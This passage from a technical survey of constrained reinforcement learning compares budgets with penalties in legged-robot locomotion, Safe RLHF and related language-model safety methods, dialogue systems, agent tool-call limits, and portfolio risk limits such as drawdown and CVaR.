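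CaT has no numerical budget. With a ceiling of 25%, an engineer can find out how much of the time a joint will be over its limit only by training a policy and measuring it. In that respect, CaT is closer to a penalty than to the budgets of Kim and colleagues.

### Slowing down before a drop

None of the three versions on the indoor course used ordinary penalties, but Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) tested a penalty-trained policy on a real four-legged robot with wheels for feet in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*. In training, they limited joint speed to 6 radians per second and torque to 75 newton metres. The hardware can manage about 8 and 100, so the robot could break a training limit without damage.

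In one test, the robot had to cross a block 20 cm high at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. The constrained policy slowed down before stepping off the block. It went over the speed limit in two short peaks and stayed within the torque limit. The penalty-trained policy sped up, and it exceeded the limits far more when the robot's wheels hit the step and when its front legs dropped. Across all the tests, each policy broke both limits at least once.

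The load on the legs at landing depends on how fast the robot was moving before it reached the edge, much as the car's crash depended on its speed a second earlier, so a check on each step alone would have acted too late. But the penalty-trained policy also learned from whole episodes and could have learned the same behavior. Lee and colleagues say that setting its penalty weights took a lot of trial and error, but they don't report how much, or how many runs they did on the robot. The result illustrates well what a constrained policy can learn, but it is weak evidence that a well-tuned penalty would have failed.

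### Budgets against tuned penalties

Kim and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure the engineering effort. In simulation, they started with a robot that knocked its body on the ground, slid its feet and walked with the wrong gait. With constraints, they fixed all three faults in three rounds of training. With penalties, they needed nine rounds, and the final robot walked slightly less well. However, the penalty weights for body contact and sliding both started at 1 and ended at 10,000 and 1,000 respectively, so an engineer with a better first guess would have finished sooner.

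Kim and colleagues also compared their constrained method with a set of 12 reward terms that they had carefully tuned for Raibo. On a simulated Raibo, the policy trained with the tuned rewards followed speed commands better, with an error of 0.36 against 0.50. The constrained method's error fell to 0.37 when they gave it a similar formula for the speed reward and new weights. Well-tuned penalties therefore worked about as well on the robot they were tuned for. The researchers then moved both methods to a simulated ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo and has differently shaped legs. Without new tuning, the constrained policy still walked well, while the one trained on rewards alone walked badly.

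Constrained methods also need tuning. Lee and colleagues compared five of them on a simulated ANYmal C with a limit on joint speed, and tuned most of them for five rounds. Without a constraint, the robot exceeded this limit 533 times per episode. P3O, which uses an almost fixed penalty, reduced this to 0.96 after five rounds. A version that puts rewards and costs on a common scale reached 0.49 in the first round. The ordinary Lagrangian method had a budget of zero, so its multiplier could only rise. It failed in its first round, with a reward of 1.7 instead of about 25, and ended at 0.99 violations per episode.

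The ranking of methods also changes from study to study. *PPO-EAL* (2026) used ANYmal C again, with limits on joint position, speed and torque. Only the Lagrangian method and two versions of the paper's own method met all the requirements, while P3O lost a large share of the reward. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) used P3O for a walking humanoid, which meant tuning a separate penalty weight for every constraint.

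The way an engineer counts violations also affects how the robot behaves. When Lee and colleagues counted each step over the speed limit as 1, the robot went over about 0.5 times per episode. When they counted the square of the excess instead, it went over 2.8 times, but by a smaller margin each time. Squaring the excess might suit a motor that tolerates slight overspeed, while counting steps might suit a part that fails at a sharp threshold.

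Huang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, because they tried nine weights for the energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. In simulation, low weights saved little energy, while high weights made the robot fall. With a budget of 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking, or 2.5 watts, the Lagrangian method met the target and kept the robot upright in runs with ten random seeds. They also had to search for a suitable budget, which took around four hours. They report that their policy used about 2.3 times less energy than the one trained with a penalty.

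P3O also met the energy budget in that study, more slowly, with its penalty weight fixed at 1. But it penalises only the excess over the budget:

reward − κ × max(0, cost − d)

where κ is the fixed weight. An ordinary penalty charges for every joule, so a high weight keeps pushing the robot to save energy even when it can barely stand. P3O stops pushing once the robot is within budget. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from stating a threshold, and less from adjusting λ.

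The study also includes a controller that replans at every step, which the simulated comparisons lacked. Huang and colleagues report that it used about six times as much energy as their policy. This is some evidence for learning a policy over replanning at every step, but the planner relied on a simplified model of the robot's body. Huang and colleagues also say that such planners usually weigh energy against other aims rather than cap it. A planner with a better model and the same energy budget might have done much better.

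Their energy figure is a proxy, each motor's torque multiplied by its speed, because they can't measure friction and heat losses accurately. A robot that stands still with bent knees scores zero, although its motors draw current to hold it up. They also found that training became less reliable as they added constraints, so they kept only two, one on energy and one on the symmetry of the gait. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 11 constraints, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the robot and how much from the method.

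### A task without a reward

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and described the task with five constraints. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random starting pose. At the end, every leg had to be within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target, and the body had to be level. Along the way, the robot had to avoid falling over, touching the floor with its body or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. With no reward, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the constraints, and training adjusts the weights. The weight for not falling settled early, while the weights for the final pose kept growing.

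Ishihara and colleagues' real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, nine of which were harder than those in the simulated tests. They don't report whether it kept within its other limits. In simulation, its body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. A policy trained this way can do anything that its constraints don't rule out. Before the researchers added a limit on leg speed, the legs swung at up to 8.9 radians per second on average, and adding it cut this to 1.1.

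Ishihara and colleagues also wrote five reward functions by hand, but none made the simulated robot stand up properly. They don't claim that every reward would fail. All five used the same penalty for falling, so the test was not a thorough search for the best weights. They accept that the method doesn't suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible, because a constraint doesn't reward the robot for doing better than the limit.

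### A check while the robot runs

These studies make a good case for stating engineering limits as budgets. Engineers can take a torque limit directly from a motor's data sheet without converting it into points of reward. The studies offer less evidence about safety. In the experiments by Kim, Chane-Sane, Lee, Huang, Ishihara and their colleagues, the costs mostly protect the robot's own motors, joints and battery, and none of them measures harm to people. The body contact constraint in Kim and colleagues' work covers only collisions with the ground or the robot's own legs, so a robot could satisfy it and still knock someone over.

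Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current methods struggle to enforce hard limits, which is the main argument for adding a safety filter on the robot itself. A filter that limits torque can be very simple. Solo-12's controller applies 4 newton metres for every radian between a joint and its target, so a joint at rest one radian from its target gets a command of 4 newton metres, above the limit of 3. A filter can cut every such command to 3, however inaccurate the simulator was.

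Even with the filter, the policy must mostly respect the limit on its own. If a robot halfway up a platform needs 4 newton metres to pull itself over the edge, cutting the torque to 3 may make it fall. The filter will rarely interfere when joints exceed the limit 0.08% of the time, but at 5.4% it could interfere often, and when the robot most needs the torque.

Other limits are harder to enforce at run time. A filter that keeps joint speeds down after a drop would have to slow the robot before the edge, so it would need a map of the ground and a model of the landing. Kim and colleagues' simulator also supplied the height of the body and its contacts with the ground, which the real robot can only estimate. Ishihara and colleagues cite earlier work that used control barrier functions on Tachyon 3.

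A filter could also protect people whom the constraints used in training didn't cover, for example by stopping the robot when a separate sensor detects somebody within two metres. But a legged robot on a staircase would fall if the filter just cut its motors, so the filter also needs a safe way to stop it.

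## Language-model experiments: single replies and whole conversations

Engineers can read a motor's torque limit off its data sheet, but people have to judge how harmful a written reply is, and a network then learns to predict their judgements. A harm budget for a language model therefore limits predicted harm, so the quality of the predictions matters as much as the way training enforces the limit.

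### Separate questions about help and harm

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the odds of preferring reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

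P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The language model is the policy, and training changes it so that its replies score higher.

People asked to choose the better of two replies may have to weigh helpfulness against safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the law is safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used separate judgements of the two qualities. Paid workers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Two workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

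The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe and unsafe marks. Rankings alone can't provide a threshold, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Training on the marks sets the threshold at zero by pushing the cost of unsafe replies above it and that of safe replies below it. A cost of 2 then means an 88% chance that the reply is unsafe.

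### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin to make the limit stricter. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier that rose and fell with a moving average of the cost.

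In each round, the researchers collected new replies and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model against those two models. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful replies and added the prompts that worked to the training set.

On test prompts that covered the 14 categories and included some of these attacks, workers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. Human evaluators also compared the models in pairs, and the researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268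 for harmlessness.

These results are mainly of historical interest because they describe a small model from 2023. They also reflect the whole procedure, including the new prompts and judgements, so they can't be attributed to the constraint alone. A narrower test in the first round compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than those of the moving multiplier.

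### One reply as one decision

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a single reply is a sequence of choices. But the reward and cost models score only the finished text, and the next training prompt doesn't depend on it, so an episode is one prompt and one reply. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that RLHF for language models traditionally treats each reply as a single step. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn conversations.

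The budget is therefore shared across prompts instead of across the turns of a conversation. A harmless reply about cooking can offset a harmful one about weapons, even if they go to different people. What the policy does in rare cases hardly affects the average harm.

Limiting the average cost is a weaker constraint here than in the robot tasks because costs can be negative. When costs are never negative, a low average limits how many episodes can go far over budget. But if 40% of replies have a cost of 2 and the other 60% have a cost of −2, the average is −0.4, which is within a limit of zero even though the cost model classifies 40% of the replies as harmful.

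A stricter limit of −1 would cut the share of harmful replies to 25% if the scores stayed at 2 and −2. But the language model could also meet the limit by making the safe replies score −3 and leaving the harmful ones unchanged. An operator who cares about that share would do better to score each harmful reply as 1 and every other reply as 0, although this is harder to optimise than a smooth score.

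### Finding the multiplier before training

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed how to compute the right multiplier in advance, which is possible because no reply affects a later prompt. (They are a different team from the one that trained the robot BRUCE.) The dualization method relies on a penalty that RLHF usually includes anyway for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they differ.

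Let r be the reward and s the safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed. The trained model must be safer than the reference model by an average margin of b:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref)  subject to  E[s] ≥ E_ref[s] + b

Here β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and E_ref is the average over the reference model's replies. For any multiplier λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x,y) + λ s(x,y)) / β ) / Z(x)

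where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of replies with a high combined score. If this policy goes back into the Lagrangian, what remains is a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β E_x [ ln E_ref [ exp( (r + λ (s − E_ref[s] − b)) / β ) ] ]

The right multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes D. D depends only on averages over replies from the reference model, so a program can score a stored batch of replies once and find λ without training anything.

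Suppose the reference model gives a frank reply half the time and a cautious one the other half. The frank reply has a reward of 2 and a safety score of −1. The cautious one has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. With β at 1 and no constraint, the best policy is cautious 27% of the time. If the required margin is 0.6, it has to be cautious 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. The formula gives odds of exp(2λ − 1), so λ must be about 1.19.

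A small error in the multiplier has little effect here. With λ at 1.1 instead of 1.19, the policy is cautious 77% of the time. The KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each λ, which removes the ties that made a fixed weight useless for the fast-or-slow agent. A weaker penalty makes the policy more sensitive to λ. With β at 0.1, raising λ from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the cautious share from 27% to 73%.

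The result requires bounded safety scores and at least one policy that exceeds the margin. The scores must also vary between replies to the same prompt, or λ may not be unique. The prompts must come from a fixed source, and the last training run must get close to the policy in the formula. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a reply that the reference model never gives still has zero probability.

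Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the first-round reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. They stored 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and computed λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. For each λ, they added λ times s to the reward and trained the model once. They used supervised training on pairs of replies, which also avoided the usual reinforcement-learning loop. The measured gains in safety were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their margins.

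The same cost model guided the training and measured those gains, so they are better evidence that the calculation works than that the replies are safe. In a separate evaluation by GPT-4, the new models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than the first-round Safe RLHF model and several others. All these tests used a single constraint.

The method needs many replies per prompt. About 600 prompts were enough for λ to settle, but with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for large margins. This is probably because small samples miss rare replies. If the reference model gives a certain kind of reply once in a thousand times, a sample of 128 replies will include it only 12% of the time.

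If the assumptions hold, one fixed weight does exactly as well as a multiplier that changes throughout training. That is hard to reconcile with the seven fixed weights that did worse than Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues may have missed the best weight, since they tested nothing between 2 and 5. Or the changing multiplier may have made training easier without changing the result it should reach. Either way, experiments on single replies offer little support for the claim that a budget on harm requires sequential methods. The reference model takes the place of the unknown odds, and anyone can sample from it without risk.

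The formula also makes training optional, because a program can draw many replies from the reference model and pick one with probability proportional to exp((r + λs)/β). The operator can then change λ from one day to the next, but every answer takes more computation.

### Confidence in the average

A model can seem to meet an average limit because of a lucky sample of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues therefore set some prompts aside for a final test. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost and release the model only if the bound is at or below the threshold:

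bound = sample average + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test replies and t depends on the accepted chance of error, about 1.28 for 10%. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 5 and the threshold is zero. With 400 replies the bound is 0.02 and the model fails. With 1,600 replies it is −0.14 and the same model passes. When a model fails, the procedure reports that it found no solution, and the operator can go back to the original. To make failure less likely, training uses a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

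The experiment consisted of 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and allowed a 10% chance of failure. None of the trials produced a model that exceeded the limit on a large separate test set. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But all 30 models also passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether that test would reject an unsafe model.

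In a single trial with a larger model, Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and judged the new method's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

The guarantee covers only the average score from the learned cost model, so it doesn't protect against that model's mistakes. It also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, but users may rephrase a request to get past the training, or a harmful request that used to be rare may become common.

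The thresholds are hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe marks, so its zero point no longer separates safe replies from unsafe ones. A threshold of −12 is stricter than one of −4, but neither corresponds to a known amount of harm. The margin that Huang and colleagues use avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same prompts, so any constant offset in the scores cancels out.

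### A fixed penalty with a certificate

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the moving multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over all the policies that appear during training. They return to a fixed penalty that, like P3O's, applies only to average cost above the threshold.

Their certificate is a theorem about the best policy under this penalty. If every reward is at most R in absolute value and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, that policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the threshold. The best policy within the threshold incurs no penalty, so another policy can beat it only if its extra reward is greater than its penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, the extra reward is at most 10, so with λ at 1,000 the average cost can exceed the threshold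 by at most 0.01. If rewards run from −10 to 10, as the theorem also allows, the extra reward can reach 20 and the same reasoning gives 0.02, twice the stated bound.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ that they don't calculate from R, so the certificate gives little information about how far their trained model may exceed the limit. The certificate also applies only to an optimal policy, which training rarely finds, and it still covers only the average. The researchers explain that a limit on every reply would mean controlling the worst of all possible replies, which would make training brittle.

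Human evaluators preferred the researchers' model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held for ordinary prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The researchers had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this figure doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### When the cost model is wrong

Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly identified the more harmful of two replies in 70% to 76% of test pairs. They correctly classified 96% of replies as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds.

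Some errors seem to come from individual words. Pandit and colleagues gave the Safe RLHF cost model a reply to a novelist who had asked how a character might pick a lock. The reply said this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith, but the cost model rated it unsafe, with a score of 0.80. It also rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the idea dangerous and unethical. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate. But a language model trained against such scores may learn to avoid certain words, including the ones it needs to warn people.

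Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons. When workers rank two harmless replies, training raises the harm score of the slightly worse one. The comparisons may distort the scores in this way, but their number alone doesn't show that they outweigh the safety labels. Six replies to a prompt give 15 pairs and only six labels, but Dai and colleagues' formula includes the labels of both replies in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of pairs.

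The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Pandit and colleagues train their cost model only to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Its classifications match human judgements about 92% of the time, and it scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Dai and colleagues had found that using a plain safety classifier's scores as the cost reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two classifiers were trained on different data, so the conflicting results may only reflect a difference in their quality. Pandit and colleagues also use deliberately strict labels, counting a reply as unsafe if it contains anything that could assist a malicious user, whatever the actual user wants. This could rule out a good deal of ordinary chemistry and medicine.

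A cost model's errors do more damage when a program selects replies for helpfulness than when it samples them at random. Suppose a program draws 20 replies to a dangerous request, ten of them harmful, and the cost model wrongly passes each harmful one independently with a probability of 15%. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the harmful replies are also the most helpful ones, and the program returns the most helpful reply that passes, it returns a harmful reply about 80% of the time. Training a policy against the same scores has a similar effect, because it rewards helpful but harmful replies that the cost model wrongly passes.

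There is good evidence of this effect for reward models. Both Huang and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier findings that optimising a learned reward too far makes the real replies worse, which the KL penalty is partly meant to prevent. The evidence for cost models is weaker. The cost model's accuracy fell from 96% to 85% after the first round of Safe RLHF, which could mean that the language model's remaining harmful replies were harder to recognise, but the researchers had also added prompts chosen to cause trouble. Human judges measured the drop to 2.45% harmful replies, so exploitation of the cost model can't explain most of it, at least on those test prompts.

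Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores lead to proportionally small violations of the limit. But they measure those errors on replies from the reference model, and a trained model may favour replies that the reference model rarely gives. Dai and colleagues recommend checking prompts and replies separately as well, which would work like a robot's safety filter. If the check used the same cost model, it would miss the same harmful replies that the cost model missed during training.

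### Why conversations are harder

The closed form for single replies doesn't apply directly to whole conversations, because the user's next message depends on the system's last reply. Applying it anyway, by storing many conversations and raising the probability of those with good scores, would also raise the probability of conversations that went well because the user happened to be patient, even though the system can't choose the user's mood. A correct calculation has to average over the user's possible reactions at every turn and work backwards from the end, as in the calculation for the courier robot's ten deliveries.

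Stored examples of fully cautious conversations also become scarce as conversations get longer. If the reference model gives a cautious reply half the time, only one in 1,024 of its ten-turn conversations is cautious throughout, so a sample of 128 stored conversations would probably contain none. For a policy that is cautious 80% of the time, the share is 11%.

The harm scores also need to change. If a conversation's score is the sum of its replies' scores, and harmless replies score below zero, then enough harmless replies can offset a harmful one. For example, twenty replies at −1 and one at 15 add up to −5. Longer conversations can offset even more harmful replies. Scores that never fall below zero would prevent this.

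Some harm may not appear in any single reply. A user could ask for a dangerous procedure in five innocent-looking pieces, and a cost model that scores each reply separately might pass them all. A cost model that scores the whole conversation may not detect the plan until the fifth question, when the user already has four of the answers, so the system, like the car approaching the lorry, has to act earlier.

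### A form filled in by telephone

Carrara and colleagues' telephone service is a simple case in which the turns affect one another. The system has ten turns to fill in three items and earns a reward only if all three are right. It misrecognizes 60% of spoken answers. Keypad entries are always correct, but each request for one has a 25% chance of making the caller hang up, which incurs a cost of 1.

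After each spoken answer, the system receives a confidence score, but the score isn't very informative. With the simulation's settings, an answer that scores above one half has only a 57% chance of being right. The system can also read the whole form back, and the caller will confirm or reject it.

With these odds, the system can succeed more often by reacting to new information. Suppose it asks for two items by keypad, which leads to a hang-up in 44% of calls, and for the third by voice. If it submits the form without checking the third item, it succeeds in 56% × 40%, or about 22% of calls. If it instead reads the form back and asks for the third item again whenever the caller rejects it, it has time for four attempts and an 87% chance that one of them is right. This raises the success rate to 49% with no extra hang-ups.

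Carrara and colleagues' system learns this behaviour without being given the probabilities. The policy takes the budget as an input, as in Boutilier and Lu's advertising problem, so an operator can choose a level of risk for each call without retraining the policy. The policy outputs both an action and a budget for the remaining turns.

For each action and each possible next budget, a neural network predicts the future reward and the future cost. The program plots these predictions as points and keeps the upper edge of the region they span. If the budget falls between two neighbouring points on this edge, the policy chooses between them at random, with odds that make the expected cost equal the budget. For example, suppose speaking leads to an expected 0.1 hang-ups by the end of the call and the keypad leads to 0.35. With a budget of 0.2, the policy uses the keypad with probability

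(0.2 − 0.1) / (0.35 − 0.1) = 0.4

and speech otherwise. Mixing two actions is always enough when there is one budget.

The program gives each practice dialogue a random budget so that it learns about every level of risk. In a separate test with a risky, high-reward corridor and a safe one, a program that explored only for reward spent nearly all its time in the risky corridor. The policy it learned did badly on small budgets because the program had rarely explored the safe corridor.

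The experiments compared the budgeted method with training a separate policy for each of several fixed penalty weights, which took ten times as many training runs. The single budgeted policy earned almost as much reward. In the dialogues, it kept to all its budgets in an evaluation with six random seeds and 1,000 test dialogues per seed, even though the paper proves that the learning rule lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence.

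A call can fail even when the system keeps to its budget. Carrara and colleagues print two sample dialogues, and both fail. With a budget of zero, the system never risks a keypad request and keeps asking aloud for the item it is least sure of until it runs out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, it starts by voice, then switches to the keypad when the answers seem unreliable. The caller rejects the form twice and hangs up at the third keypad request.

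The budget holds only on average, so that third request can be consistent with it even if the caller hangs up. Two keypad requests in every call would use 0.44 of the 0.5 budget, leaving room for a third in 44% of the calls that get that far. The simulated caller is no more likely to hang up at the third request than at the first, which is probably not true of real callers.

The same method did less well in simulated driving. With a budget of zero, the car should never have entered the oncoming lane, but the average cost was about 0.1. Carrara and colleagues suggest that the network underestimated future cost, either because it only approximates the true values or because it learned from a limited sample of outcomes. Such a small error would often be harmless when the budget limits hang-ups, but in driving it could cause a head-on collision. The policy had no separate check to keep the car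 in its lane.

The dialogue result is some of the clearest support for managing a budget step by step, since the best use of the keypad depends on what the system has heard so far. It doesn't prove that the system had to learn, because the experiment compared only two learning methods, and an engineer who knew the error and hang-up rates could work out a good policy in advance. Those rates would be hard to estimate for real callers.

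### Budgets on tokens and tool calls

A language model working as an agent can call tools to look up records, send messages or run programs, and its operator may limit the number of calls or tokens it can use on a task. Unlike a budget on hang-ups, this limit can hold in every episode, because a counter outside the model can stop the agent when it reaches the limit. The operator needs neither a cost model nor a multiplier to enforce it. Learning can still help the agent decide which calls are worth making, since what it finds in one record determines whether it needs another.

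Such a budget limits the number of calls an agent makes, and prevents harm only by accident. Deleting a customer's account may take one call, the same as reading it. A tighter limit can even make the agent more dangerous. Suppose a service agent needs one call to check a caller's identity, one to find the order and one to issue a refund. If it is limited to two calls, it can still issue the refund by skipping the identity check.

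An operator who wants to limit harm has to count it separately, for instance by adding 1 to a total for every refund sent to the wrong person. Somebody must find out which refunds were wrong, often weeks after the conversation ended. A cap on the total value of refunds is easier to enforce and limits the company's losses, but it doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

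## Trading: market models and tests on past prices

A trading firm can measure its losses to the cent, so it needs no cost model to enforce a budget on them. It must still decide over what period to add them up. Suppose a firm lets a trading agent lose at most 2% of its portfolio in a day, and the agent loses exactly 2% on twelve days in a row. The agent never breaks the limit, because the limit resets every morning, but the portfolio has shrunk by 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%.

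Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far. If a portfolio grows from 100 to 120 and then drops to 96, its drawdown is 24/120, or 20%, although the investor has lost only 4% of the original money. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall over a period. An agent with a drawdown limit needs to know the portfolio's current value and its peak to work out how much more it can lose. Only gains restore this allowance, and a new peak restores it fully.

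CVaR is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If the five worst losses in 100 equally likely days are 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 6%, whatever order the days come in. But the portfolio falls by 26.8% if the five bad days follow one another, whereas it may recover in between if they are months apart. A CVaR limit on daily losses therefore has the same weakness as the 2% cap. To limit the damage over a year, the firm has to apply CVaR to the loss over the whole year.

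### One period or many

In the portfolio problem that Harry Markowitz set out in 1952, an investor divides money among several assets once, weighing expected return against variance. An investor can repeat this one-shot optimisation every month, which may work well if trading is cheap and nothing bought this month restricts the choice next month.

A large seller doesn't have that freedom. Suppose a fund must sell 10,000 shares within an hour, and every 1,000 shares in an order lower the price of the whole order by 10 cents a share. Selling everything in one order costs the fund $1 a share, or $10,000. Ten orders of 1,000 shares cost 10 cents a share, or $1,000 in total, if the price recovers after each one. But the fund loses money on its unsold shares if the price drops for other reasons while it waits. If the fund knows all these effects, it can set the schedule before it starts. It needs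 a policy only if it wants to react to what it learns while selling, such as how many buyers turn up.

Market makers must constantly adjust their prices in response to trades. A market maker offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a slightly higher one, the ask, and earns the difference when customers accept both offers. If it has just bought 500 shares, it should usually lower both prices to attract buyers and put off sellers. Hedging decisions also depend on earlier trades. A bank that has sold an option holds some of the underlying shares to offset its risk, and whether it should trade today depends on how many it already holds and the cost of trading.

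Even Markowitz's own criterion can lead an investor to abandon an earlier plan when there are several periods. Suppose an investor scores each plan by its mean minus 5% of its variance. A first investment will leave the investor with 100 or 140, with equal chance. If it leaves 140, the investor can accept a bet that adds 14 or loses 2, also with equal chance. Before the first result is known, the investor plans to refuse the bet. Accepting it would raise the mean from 120 to 123 but the variance from 400 to 561, which would cut the score from 100 to about 95. Once the investor has 140, however, the bet adds 6 on average with a variance of only 64. Accepting it now raises the score by 2.8, so the investor takes the bet.

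In *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation* (2010), Basak and Chabakauri derived a time-consistent alternative. Their investor picks the best plan at each date, knowing that the same investor will choose again at every later date.

### An exact rule for drawdown

Grossman and Zhou solved the drawdown problem exactly in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (1993), for an investor who can hold cash and a risky asset. The investor's wealth must never fall below a fixed share of its peak, say 80%. The best policy is to invest in the risky asset in proportion to the wealth above this floor. The ratio depends on the asset's expected return and volatility and on the investor's attitude to risk.

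With a multiplier of 2 and a peak of 100, the investor starts with 2 × (100 − 80) = 40 in the risky asset. If wealth falls to 90, the amount falls to 20, and at 82 it is 4. If wealth rises to 120, the floor rises to 96 and the investor holds 48. The policy is a single formula and requires no training. However, Grossman and Zhou assume that the investor knows the probabilities of the asset's returns and can trade at every instant. If the investor trades once a day with a multiplier of 2, wealth will drop below the floor when the asset loses more than half its value in a day. With a multiplier of 10, this will happen after a fall of more than 10%.

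The moving floor makes a large difference. An older rule, constant proportion portfolio insurance, uses the same formula with a floor fixed at its starting level. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) tested the older rule on three US index funds from 2020 to 2022, with a floor at 80% of the starting value and a multiplier of 3. On QQQ, a fund of mostly technology shares, the maximum drawdown was 36.1%, slightly more than the 35.6% from simply holding the fund. Once a portfolio has grown from 100 to 120, this rule puts all of it into the fund, since 3 × (120 − 80) = 120. A floor at 80% of the peak would have risen to 96 and allowed only 72 in the fund. That probably explains why the older rule gave no protection when prices fell from their peak.

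### A limit on the final loss

Regulators and investors often limit the loss at the end of a period instead of the drawdown during it. Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, study an investor who trades continuously and must keep the CVaR of the final loss below a set figure. They treat this as a hard limit on the strategy, but like any CVaR limit, it allows individual losses much larger than that figure.

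Their method replaces the limit on CVaR with a penalty. For a given multiplier λ and threshold η, the program solves a problem without the limit, in which each unit of final loss above η adds a penalty of λ/0.05 when the limit covers the worst 5% of cases. If λ is 0.5 and η is 10, a final loss of 12 adds a penalty of 20. The program then searches for the right λ and η. It narrows the range for η by about 38% with each new solution. For λ, it repeatedly tries the middle of the range, then discards the lower half if the CVaR is too high or the upper half if it is too low.

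Hu and colleagues prove that this search converges to the best strategy within the limit if the investor's objective is strictly convex and some strategy stays strictly within the limit. Strict convexity leaves only one best strategy for each pair of λ and η. This rules out the ties that can make a fixed penalty fail, so a penalty with the right weight leads to the same strategy as the limit.

The tests used four model markets, including one where the investor has an income that no available asset can hedge and two where trading fast is expensive. When the limit was loose, the method reproduced the classic strategy that Robert Merton derived for an investor with no such limit. When it was tight, the investor took less risk from the start, cut it further after losses, and maintained it after gains. Near the end, an investor who was ahead sometimes took more risk. This makes sense because someone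 far ahead is unlikely to finish among the worst 5% of cases, so extra risk hardly affects the CVaR.

The limit applies only to the final loss, so it does not restrict drawdowns before then. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100 ends without a loss despite a 33% drawdown. In the experiments on four markets, the CVaR measured at earlier dates also stayed below the final limit, but no theorem guarantees this. The program is given the equations for all four markets, so the study supports planning with a policy but gives no evidence about learning one.

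### Pricing and limiting inventory

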